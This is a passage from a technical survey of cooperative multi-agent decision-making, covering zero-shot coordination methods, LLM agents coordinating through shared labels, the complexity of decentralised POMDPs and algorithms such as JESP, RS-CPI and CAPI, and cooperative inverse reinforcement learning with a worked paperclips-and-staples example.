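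### Many partners or many kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play is one of several methods for finding a policy with a high average payoff across a population of partners. The success of these methods depends on how varied the population is. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four agents that start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own team and 77 in cross-play, and Fictitious Co-Play raised the cross-play score only to 236.

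Kang and colleagues create more varied partners by penalising them for entering randomly chosen states. A partner penalised for taking the usual route finds another way to do the task. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, and does not observe which states are penalised for them. The method gradually stops penalising states that are essential to the task. It scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play.

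Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the task instead of the partner. Their agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. Habits that work in only one kitchen are of little use in the others, so the agent has to learn more general ways of cooperating.

After three billion training steps, Jha and colleagues tested the agents with new partners in the five standard kitchens, which had been left out of training. The agents had higher cross-play scores than agents trained in those kitchens, including agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In 100 other new kitchens, the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and by another leading single-kitchen method scored zero. Training Jha and colleagues' agents further in one standard kitchen improved their cross-play there but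 made them worse in new kitchens.

### Language models and labels

Language models read a description of the game, so two of them share its labels, whereas Other-Play assumes that agents have no labels in common. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that shared labels sometimes help models coordinate. In a small card game, models that wrote their policies as code each chose, independently, to match A with 1 and C with 2, and they scored almost perfectly in cross-play. Other-Play would have chosen a safe option with a lower payoff.

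In other games, the labels suggested several conventions. Hayler and colleagues used a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal reduces the payoff by 5. Some models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for the cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they used "off" for the cat. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Mixed pairs scored much less than the 5 they could have got by showing the animal.

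Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75 per cent of the time without being told this, but only about 5 per cent of the time when told. The rest of the time, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Newer or more capable models did not reliably do better.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary signals and roles. The models consistently showed the animal and earned 5. Across nine games, the instruction reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

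### What to aim for instead of an equilibrium

Each of these methods replaces the team's own equilibrium with another target, and each target suits a different kind of partner.

| Target | Assumption about the partner |
|---|---|
| Highest payoff in self-play | It comes from the same training run |
| Highest J_OP | It also uses Other-Play, with the same symmetries and the same way of breaking ties |
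| The joint policy that a high entropy bonus singles out | It trained with a similarly high bonus |
| Best response to a population | It behaves like the partners in the population |
| Highest self-play payoff across many environments | It has habits that fit general ways of cooperating |
| Following a shared text | Its designer gave it the same text |

If a designer is wrong about the partner, the agent can earn nothing. In the lever game, an agent paired with a population of self-play agents does best by choosing one of the nine equal levers. That earns only 0.11, but the odd lever would earn nothing, because self-play agents never choose it. Likewise, a robot that meets an unfamiliar human cannot assume the person follows Other-Play.

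The designers' choice of learning rule in the lever game is itself a common-payoff game:

| | Designer 2 uses self-play | Designer 2 uses Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer 1 uses self-play** | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Designer 1 uses Other-Play** | 0 | 0.9 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both designers to use self-play, or for both to use Other-Play. If everyone else uses self-play, a designer who switches to Other-Play lowers the expected payoff from 0.11 to 0. Switching raises the expected payoff only if more than about 11 per cent of potential partners use Other-Play.

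## Decentralised POMDPs: teams whose members see different things

A planner who sets every agent's policy before play begins can give them all the same convention. Planning in a decentralised POMDP is still much harder than planning for one agent, because each agent must act on observations its teammates may never learn about. No algorithm can find the team optimum in polynomial time in every case. Improving one agent's policy at a time takes less computation but guarantees an equilibrium at best. Another approach treats the team as a single decision-maker that chooses rules for acting on private information, instead of choosing actions directly. This preserves the optimum, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the amount of private information.

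### Why one belief is not enough

An agent that cannot see the state can replace its history with a belief, which gives the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. If two histories lead to the same belief, the same plan is best after both. Planners use this to solve a POMDP, which is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Garrido-Merchán explains that the method works because that one agent's history contains all the information in the system about the hidden state.

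In a decentralised POMDP, an agent's best action can depend on its teammates' policies as well as its belief about the hidden state. Suppose two rescuers with private signals earn 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other door, and −20 if they split up. Rescuer 1's signal points left, so the victim is on the left with probability 0.8. If rescuer 2 always enters left, rescuer 1 should do the same, for an expected payoff of 6. If rescuer 2 always enters right, rescuer 1's belief about the victim is unchanged, but right is now the better door because it earns −6 on average, while left is certain to earn −20.

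An agent therefore needs a joint belief about the state and its teammates' histories, because those histories determine what the teammates will do. Rescuer 1 can work out that there is a 0.68 probability that rescuer 2's signal also points left. But rescuer 2's best response to that signal depends on how rescuer 1 responds to its own. Garrido-Merchán notes that this reasoning leads to an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, and that in general no finite summary of an agent's history is enough.

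Private signals can be worthless to a team. A planner who saw both signals would earn 6 on average, whatever the penalty for entering different doors. Rescuers who each follow their own signal average 5.36 if the penalty is 2, but −0.4 if it is 20. When the penalty is 20, they do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which earns 0 on average. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so a learning agent that ignores its observations may be behaving optimally.

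### Counting policies

Without a belief to plan from, a planner has to choose an action for every sequence of observations an agent might receive. The sequences don't need to include the agent's own past actions, because a deterministic policy and the observations determine them. If an agent has A actions and O possible observations and makes its first move before observing anything, there are 1 + O + … + Oᵀ⁻¹ possible sequences over T steps. The number of deterministic policies is A raised to that number. The table extends the earlier example of two actions and two observations.

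| Steps | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 31 | 2³¹, about 2.1 billion | 2⁶², about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6 | 63 | 2⁶³, about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2¹²⁶, about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |

Each extra step roughly squares the number of policies. A computer evaluating a billion joint policies per second would need about 146 years for the five-step problem. A single agent also has 2³¹ policies over five steps, but its planner can use beliefs to avoid examining most of them.

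### Planning is harder than for one agent

A better search algorithm cannot remove this difficulty in general. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove that deciding whether a team can reach a given expected payoff is NEXP-complete, a result they first published in 2000. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of them. The result holds even with only two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states.

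| Problem | What the agents observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP, one agent | The state | P-complete |
| POMDP, one agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP, three or more agents | Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Their observations together may still leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No one knows whether PSPACE-complete or NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but NEXP-complete problems provably have none. Bernstein and colleagues expect that solving them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Chu and Halpern's NP-completeness result is for team games whose whole tree of moves is written out. The description of a Dec-POMDP can be exponentially shorter than its tree, so the same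 kind of problem can be exponentially harder relative to the length of its input.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team game. The puzzle specifies which types of square tile may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. It asks whether tiles can fill an n × n grid without breaking these rules, starting with a given type in the top left corner. In the game:

1. Chance picks two squares of the grid at random, one bit of their coordinates at a time.
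2. Agent 1 sees only the coordinates of the first square, and agent 2 sees only those of the second.
3. Each agent names a tile type for its square.
4. The team loses 1 if the two answers reveal a mistake: different tiles for the same square, incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile in the top left corner.

Each agent's policy names a tile for every square, so it describes a complete tiling. The agents sometimes receive the same square, so they can avoid every loss only if they use the same tiling. They also sometimes receive neighbouring squares, so their shared tiling must obey the rules. The team can therefore guarantee no loss exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A single agent that saw both squares would have a far easier task, because it could choose a compatible pair of tiles each time without following one complete tiling.

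A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares needs only 40 steps, ten for each of the four coordinates. The number of states stays small because the state records how the two squares are related, not where they are. But each agent's policy has to cover more than a million squares.

Decentralised POMDPs are no easier to solve when the agents' observations together reveal the state, a case called a Dec-MDP. Bernstein and colleagues show this for three agents by adding one that sees everything but has only one action, so it can neither help the other two nor tell them what it sees. They leave open whether Dec-MDPs with two agents are equally hard, but Garrido-Merchán's more recent table lists Dec-MDPs as NEXP-complete without excepting the two-agent case.

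### Approximation, endless play and an easier case

In the tiling game, one misplaced tile barely lowers the team's average reward, because the two squares that expose it are rarely drawn. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast way to find nearly optimal policies. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) reports that Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein ruled this out in 2003 by showing that approximating the optimum is as hard as finding it.

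With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some joint policy reaches a given expected payoff. Garrido-Merchán notes that this problem is undecidable even for one agent, which is a special case of a Dec-POMDP. If the team discounts later rewards, a planner can still get arbitrarily close to the optimum by planning for only a large enough number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, stopping after 66 steps loses less than 0.01. But an agent with two possible observations has 2⁶⁶ − 1 possible observation histories over those steps, so planning this way is possible only in principle.

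Some teams face a much easier problem. Goldman and Zilberstein describe two robots that try to meet on a grid, where each knows its own location but can't see the other. Three conditions hold:

- **Independent transitions.** The state splits into one part per agent, and each agent's actions affect only its own part.
- **Independent observations.** What an agent observes depends only on its own part of the state and its own actions.
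- **Joint observability.** The agents' observations together reveal the full state.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each agent then knows its own part of the state exactly and needs to remember only that and the time. A robot on a grid of 25 squares needs 250 instructions for ten steps, instead of one for every path it might have taken. A computer can write down and check a joint policy of this size in polynomial time, so the problem falls from NEXP to NP. The robots still have to plan together because the reward depends on where both of them are.

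Small changes can break these conditions. If both robots push the same obstacle, where each ends up depends on the other's action. If one robot carries a torch, the light can change what the other sees. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that without independent observations, or without joint observability, an agent again needs its whole sequence of observations.

### Improving one agent at a time

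Planners often settle for an equilibrium instead. JESP (joint equilibrium-based search for policies), which Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced in 2003, alternates best responses:

1. Give every agent an initial policy.
2. Choose one agent and hold the policies of all the others fixed.
3. Find that agent's best response by solving a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and the other agents' histories.
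4. Repeat with the next agent, and stop when no agent can improve.

When its teammates' policies are fixed, an agent knows how they will respond to whatever they see, so it does not need to reason through an endless hierarchy of beliefs. The search improves one agent's policy at a time, and like any sequence of improving switches in a finite common-payoff game, it must end at a Nash equilibrium.

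The equilibrium may be poor, as in the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10. In the rescue problem, private signals alone can cause this. With a penalty of 10 for splitting up, the payoffs are:

| | Always left | Always right | Follow signal | Oppose signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always left** | 0 | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| **Always right** | −10 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| **Follow signal** | −2 | −2 | 2.8 | −6.8 |
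| **Oppose signal** | −8 | −8 | −6.8 | −9.2 |

Suppose rescuer 1 responds first. If rescuer 2 starts by always entering left, rescuer 1 does the same and the search stops at a payoff of 0. If rescuer 2 starts by following its signal or doing the opposite, both rescuers end up following their signals and earn 2.8. In this problem, ignoring the signals is an inferior equilibrium whenever the penalty is between 6 and 18.75. Neither rescuer gains by being the only one to follow its signal, because the two would then split up too often.

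JESP avoids searching all joint policies, but each best response can still take a lot of computation. By the last move of a five-step problem with two possible observations per step, a teammate can have any of 16 observation histories, and this number doubles with every extra step.

### Agents with little memory

Sinha and colleagues avoid this growth by giving each agent a small, fixed number of memory states. At each step, an agent uses its latest observation and current memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. With two memory states, an agent can carry one bit from each step to the next.

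Their algorithm, RS-CPI (risk-seeking conservative policy iteration), works backwards from the last step. At each step it finds the best action and next memory state for one agent in every situation, with all other rules fixed. It adds two changes, the temporary optimism (risk-seeking) described earlier and conservative updates:

new rule = (1 − α) × old rule + α × best response

Full best responses would make every policy deterministic after one round. The team might then never visit some situations, and the agents would have no reason to improve their behaviour there. With α below 1, an agent keeps some probability on its old actions, so the team keeps visiting a wider range of situations.

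Sinha and colleagues prove that no update lowers the objective while the level of optimism is fixed. Under the same condition, the process converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its rule at a single time step. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent might still gain by changing its rules at two steps together. Suppose an agent sees a coin, stores one bit, and must later name the side it saw. If it always stores 0 and always answers "heads", it is right half the time. To be right every time, it has to change both rules, because a more useful bit doesn't help if the answer ignores it, and using the bit to answer doesn't help if it is always 0.

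One pass of the algorithm takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and memory states, and its memory use grows linearly with the horizon. But the convergence theorem does not bound the number of passes. Sinha and colleagues tested teams of two agents and compared them with two planners that let agents remember several recent observations. The table gives results for the better of those planners, the full algorithm with two memory states, and versions with one or both changes removed.

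| Problem and horizon | Better earlier planner | RS-CPI | Conservative only | Risk-seeking only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 13.76 | 8.42 | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| Dec-Tiger, 100 | 170.91 | 120.30 | 91.93 | −200.00 | −200.00 |
| Recycling Robots, 1,000 | 3,078.02 | 3,077.63 | 3,074.56 | 3,071.01 | 3,071.01 |
| Cooperative Box Pushing, 50 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 | 435.48 | 294.58 | 404.04 |
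| Mars Rovers, 100 | 249.92 | 252.63 | 178.60 | 249.29 | 178.40 |

RS-CPI comes close to or beats the earlier planners in three of the four problems. It falls well short in long games of Dec-Tiger, where two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and decide when to open a door. Without conservative updates, the agents earn −2 per step, the payoff for listening forever.

How much each change helps depends on the problem. Risk-seeking accounts for almost all of the improvement in Mars Rovers, conservative updates matter most in Dec-Tiger, and Box Pushing needs both. Sinha and colleagues tuned the settings for the full algorithm and reused them for the reduced versions, so the reduced versions might do better if tuned separately. The full algorithm's scores are also the best of five random starts.

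More memory helps most in Dec-Tiger. Over 100 steps, agents with one, two, three and four memory states scored −123, 120, 145 and 152. In Mars Rovers, the score stayed between about 252 and 254 for one to three memory states.

Agents with one memory state can still coordinate because their rules depend on the time step. In Box Pushing, both robots move forward at step 1, turn towards the large box at step 2 and push it together at step 3. If the first robot fails to move at step 1, it turns and pushes a small box alone, which earns a small reward and resets the game. Each robot can infer from the time step what its partner is probably doing. Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a benchmark's difficulty by how much memory the agents need, as well as by its size.

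### A coordinator that hands out rules

Anything all the agents observe can help them coordinate. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that agree to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it isn't. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis built a general method on this idea in 2013.

One approach to decentralised POMDPs splits each agent's information into a common part that everyone knows and a private part. An imagined coordinator sees only the common part. It cannot choose the agents' actions directly because good actions depend on private information. Instead, it gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. The agents apply their prescriptions, the coordinator sees any new common information, and the process repeats.

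The team doesn't need a real coordinator during play because, as Sokota and colleagues point out, each agent can run a copy of the coordinator's program. All the copies receive the same common information, so they produce the same prescriptions.

In the rescue problem, a prescription tells a rescuer which door to enter for each signal. Each rescuer has four, the same four plans as in the payoff table, so the coordinator has 16 pairs to choose from. Now suppose rescuer 1 can knock on the wall before they enter, and both know whether it knocked. The coordinator first prescribes "knock if your signal points left, otherwise stay silent". Its belief covers the victim's location and both signals:

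| Victim | Signals of rescuers 1 and 2 | Before the knock | After the knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left, left | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Left | Left, right | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Left | Right, left | 0.08 | 0 |
| Left | Right, right | 0.02 | 0 |
| Right | Left, left | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Right | Left, right | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Right | Right, left | 0.08 | 0 |
| Right | Right, right | 0.32 | 0 |

After a knock, the victim is on the left with probability 0.8. The coordinator's best second prescription is for both rescuers to enter left, regardless of rescuer 2's signal. The team earns 6 on average, as much as a planner who saw both signals would. The knock is informative only because of the first prescription. If rescuer 1 were told to knock whatever its signal, the coordinator's belief would not change.

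The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a single belief, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and all the private information. Garrido-Merchán gives the theorem that, when common information never shrinks, every joint policy of the team corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same expected payoff, and vice versa. An optimal coordinator therefore gives a team optimum, not just an equilibrium. It can change several agents' rules at once, so it doesn't get stuck at the equilibrium where the rescuers ignore their signals. The construction also works for CIRL, where the human's goal is private.

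Sokota and colleagues compared methods on six tiny card games. Q-learning for the coordinator solved all six. Hysteretic Q-learning and two other multi-agent methods each solved four, independent Q-learning solved three, and an actor-critic method with a centralised critic solved one.

### Planning with no common information

If the agents observe nothing in common, the coordinator learns nothing after play begins, so it is the same as the planner, which chooses a fixed sequence of decision rules in advance. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues developed this case in 2016 using the occupancy state, a probability distribution over the state of the world and every agent's history, given the rules chosen so far. The third column of the table above is the occupancy state of the rescue problem after the rescuers receive their signals.

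The current occupancy state and the next set of rules determine the next occupancy state, because the distribution already accounts for chance. The Dec-POMDP therefore becomes a deterministic planning problem with a continuous state. For any fixed sequence of future rules, the expected payoff is an average weighted by the probabilities in the occupancy state, so it is linear in those probabilities. The optimal value at each occupancy state is the highest value any of these linear functions takes there, so the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex. A POMDP's optimal value function has the same shape, and some POMDP methods use this shape to reuse plans at other beliefs. Planners can adapt these methods to Dec-POMDPs.

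One such method, feature-based heuristic search value iteration, is among the earlier planners that Sinha and colleagues compared with RS-CPI. Calculating occupancy states requires the transition and observation probabilities, so learning agents cannot use this method directly.

### Where the exponential cost returns

The coordinator's problem has one decision-maker but far more options. An agent with A actions and m possible pieces of private information has Aᵐ prescriptions. Garrido-Merchán counts them for several small teams:

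| Agents | Private observations | Actions | Prescriptions per agent | Joint choices at one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | About 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

When agents have no common information, each agent's private information is its whole history, which gets longer at every step. In the problem with two actions and two observations, an agent has 2 possible rules at the first step, then 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 at the next four. Multiplying these gives 2³¹, the number of policies the agent has for five steps. The coordinator divides the search into steps but doesn't change the number of joint policies. Bernstein and colleagues' result means that no reduction can remove this difficulty in general, so these methods work best when the agents have little private information.

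CAPI (cooperative approximate policy iteration), by Sokota and colleagues, uses neural networks to search the coordinator's options. At each decision, one network generates a limited number of joint prescriptions. The algorithm calculates the expected immediate reward and the possible next beliefs for each, and a second network estimates the value of those beliefs. CAPI chooses the best joint prescription and trains both networks on the result.

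The first network stores a separate distribution over actions for each piece of private information, so it doesn't need a probability for every complete prescription. Gradient learning with this shortcut guarantees only a local optimum, although CAPI may escape it by comparing whole prescriptions. The other shortcut, a compact description of the belief, can still grow exponentially.

Sokota and colleagues tested CAPI on a trading game. Two players each privately receive one of 12 items, and each then says one of 12 words in public. Both then secretly request one of 144 possible trades, and earn 1 only if both ask to swap the items they hold. They can succeed every time by using the words as a code for the items. Without communication, they succeed at most once in 144 games. The first player alone has 12¹², or nearly nine trillion, possible prescriptions for what to say.

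CAPI found an optimal joint policy in 30 of 32 runs. None of the five multi-agent learning methods found one in any of their 32 runs, even though some played up to 100 million games. In a simplified form of bridge with more than 50,000 states, CAPI succeeded in 18 of 32 runs and the others never did. CAPI needed far fewer games, but the counts are not comparable because CAPI was given the rules and followed every possible outcome instead of sampling one.

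CAPI does not scale to Hanabi. The Bayesian action decoder, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same coordinator with rougher approximations and performs well in two-player Hanabi. But Sokota and colleagues found that the decoder could not solve one of their six tiny games.

### What sharing information is worth

More information never lowers a team's best achievable payoff, but communicating may be expensive. In the rescue problem, the value of rescuer 1's knock is the difference between 6 and the best payoff without it:

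| Penalty for splitting up | Best payoff without the knock | Value of the knock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.36 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 |

The knock is worth more as the penalty rises to 18.75. Above that, rescuers who can't communicate ignore their signals and never split up, so the knock's value stays at 6.

Choosing what to communicate is itself a planning problem. Goldman and Zilberstein found that allowing messages did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. Even if the agents share everything they observe, the team faces a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard.

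In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) identify conditions that make the problem easier. In their model, agents share some information automatically and can share more in exchange for a lower team reward. The main condition is that whenever one agent's action influences another agent, the second must learn through automatic sharing everything the first knew when it acted. Witsenhausen's counterexample violates this condition, because the second agent sees the effect of the first agent's move but not the number that prompted it. The knock example also violates it, because rescuer 1 doesn't reveal its signal. If it did, the knock would add no information, and the coordinator's belief would no longer depend on the rule for knocking. A planner could then calculate beliefs without considering every rule the agents might have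 used earlier.

Liu and colleagues also require the following:

- Different beliefs about the state must predict noticeably different joint observations, so that the team can safely forget old information.
- Agents must decide what to share using only common information. Otherwise the decision to share can itself carry a hidden message, which makes planning NP-hard.
- Choosing the best prescriptions for a single step must be easy.

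Under two further technical conditions, and for several standard ways of sharing information, their algorithm gets within any fixed distance of the team optimum in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The last condition in the list is strong, because choosing prescriptions for a single step is NP-hard in general.

Liu and colleagues tested their learning algorithm in Dec-Tiger and a 3 × 3 grid problem. Agents always learned one another's information one step later, but could share it sooner for a penalty subtracted from their reward. The scores are averages over 20 runs, after subtracting these penalties. They are not comparable with Sinha and colleagues' scores because Liu and colleagues rescaled the rewards.

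| | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 per item | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Scores were generally higher when the penalty for communicating was smaller, except that full sharing scored far below no extra sharing in the longer grid problem. Information shared without a penalty cannot lower the best achievable score, so the algorithm must have failed to learn a good policy with the extra information.

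Agents that plan during play may also choose badly because they hold different beliefs. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, describe two agents searching for fires. Each has found its own cell empty but hasn't told the other. Each is therefore most uncertain about the other's cell, so both choose the joint plan of swapping places. They agree on the plan, but they only recheck two empty cells. If they had pooled their observations, both would have chosen to inspect a third cell.

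In Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's method, each agent considers what its teammate might have seen and calculates how likely each joint plan is to be the best one given all the information the team has so far. The agent selects the most likely plan if its probability is high enough and communicates otherwise. It also checks whether its teammate would reach the same conclusion. The plans are fixed sequences of actions, so even the best of them may be worse than a plan that reacts to later observations.

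## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: finding the best pair of policies

Planning for a team is easier in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) because only the human has private information, namely the goal, and the goal never changes. A planner that chooses both policies needs to track only the current state and the robot's belief about the goal. In the best pair of policies, the human sometimes gives up a little immediate reward to show the robot what they want. Finding that pair can still take too much computation, because the robot needs a good response to everything the human might do.

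### The parts of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. The table lists the game's parts, along with the paper's example of a human and a robot making office supplies.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | Paperclips and staples made so far, and the round |
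| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | Probability of the next state | Adds the human's items in round 1 and the robot's in round 2 |
| Θ | Possible reward parameters θ | Numbers from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward both players receive | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
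| P₀ | Distribution over starting states and θ, which both players know | No items, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | 1 |

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. The human's policy can depend on θ and on the history of states and actions, whereas the robot's can depend only on the history. That history does not include the rewards, which would often reveal θ.

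### Watching an expert or being taught

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with building a helpful robot this way. First, if the robot watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

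The second problem is that IRL assumes the human acts as well as possible in isolation. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show an observer where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted the robot to take over would demonstrate these things, and a robot designed to help would ask about them.

A CIRL designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. The shared payoff depends on θ and on what the robot does later, so the human gains by making θ easier to infer and the robot gains by inferring it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses "pedagogic" for human actions that teach, and "pragmatic" for a robot's interpretation that takes the teaching into account. Some earlier models of assistance treat the human as part of the environment, with a fixed policy, so they leave out this incentive to teach.

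In the CIRL framework, IRL is the robot's best response to a human expert who ignores the robot. These two policies form an equilibrium only if ignoring the robot is also the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

### Why the robot's belief is enough

The coordinator construction for decentralised POMDPs is simpler in CIRL because the state and all past actions are common information and only θ is private. The coordinator's hidden state is therefore a pair (s, θ), with |S| × |Θ| possible values. No private histories build up, so a game with 100 world states and 10 possible goals has 1,000 hidden states however long it lasts.

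At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a prescription δ for the human, which assigns an action to every possible θ. When the human then plays aᴴ, the coordinator updates its belief b about the goal:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise

The coordinator sees exactly what the robot sees, so the coordinator's belief is also the robot's belief. Because a POMDP planner needs only a belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that in some optimal pair of policies, the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depend only on those and θ. The human can also calculate the robot's belief, so neither player has to reason through the infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs that arises in other Dec-POMDPs.

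The coordinator still has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| choices at each step. If each player has four actions, that is 64 choices for two goals and more than four million for ten. The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of goals.

### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies example is small enough to solve by hand. The robot moves last and its reward is linear in θ, so it should act as if θ equalled its mean under the robot's belief.

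An expert who ignores the robot makes 2 staples if θ is below 0.5 and 2 paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three actions are equally good, and we can suppose the expert makes one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees 2 staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of either item.

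The human's choice in round 1 therefore decides both rounds:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total payoff | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, making one of each lowers the human's own contribution from 1.02 to 1 but raises the robot's from 45.9 to 50. The total of 51 exceeds 92(1 − θ) when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and 92θ when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554), so the human should make one of each between these cutoffs. Expert demonstration is therefore not a best response to the robot's best response, so the two policies are not an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if the robot's software assumes that users act as lone experts.

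The robot has no reason to change its policy in return. After 2 staples, the average θ is now about 0.22, so 90 staples is still best. After one of each, the average is still 0.5. The new pair of policies is therefore an equilibrium.

With θ uniform between 0 and 1, the expert pair earns 69 on average. The gain from teaching rises from zero at θ = 41/92 to 5 at θ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at 51/92. The average gain is the area of this triangle, ½ × 10/92 × 5 = 25/92, so the new pair earns about 69.27. The improvement is small because teaching helps for only about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ, but it recovers nearly all the payoff lost to the robot's ignorance, since the pair would earn about 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Teaching too often lowers the average. If the human made one of each whenever θ lay between 1/3 and 2/3, the pair would earn about 68.11, which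 is less than the expert pair earns.

The argument against the expert pair depends on how the robot responds when the human makes one of each. An expert does this only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero, so the robot's response doesn't affect the expected payoff. If the robot responded by making 90 staples, the human would never gain by making one of each, and expert demonstration would be part of an equilibrium worth 69. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by having the robot treat one of each as evidence that θ is 0.5.

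Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that CIRL games can have equilibria below the team optimum. In his example, the human demonstrates a route in a place where lava makes no difference, and the robot later chooses between a place with lava and one without. The human has one of two equally likely goals, which differ only in whether lava is good or bad. Several demonstration routes are equally good. If the human picks one of them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and if the robot ignores which route the human took, the human has no reason to pick carefully. They could do better by letting one route mean that lava is good and another that it is bad. The opposite code would work just as well, as with the two symbols for heads and tails.

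### A navigation experiment

The human's best response is harder to compute when the demonstration is a whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested an approximate method on a grid. For the first half of each game, a simulated human steers the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then starts from a random square and moves on its own. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a known point, and θ is the list of weights. The robot infers θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people usually take high-reward paths.

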